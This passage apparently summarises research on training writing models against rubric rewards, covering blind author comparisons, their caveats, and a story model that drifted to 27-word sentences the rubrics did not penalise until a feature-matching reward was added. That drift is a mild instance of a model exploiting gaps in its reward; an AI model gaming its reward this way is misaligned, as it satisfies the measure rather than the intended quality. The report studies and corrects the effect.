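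In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, the authors preferred the trained policy to the original model 16 times out of 18. For stories, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. Neither result is likely to be chance. But the authors had also designed the method, and their main complaint about the original model's sections was that they read like miniature papers, which the rubrics penalise. They also didn't compare the trained policy with one trained on the original rubrics, which would have shown how much the refitting contributed.

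The story policy had also learned to write longer sentences, which its rubrics did not detect. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals and 13 before training. The group added a small program that rewards stories for matching the originals on measurable features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.
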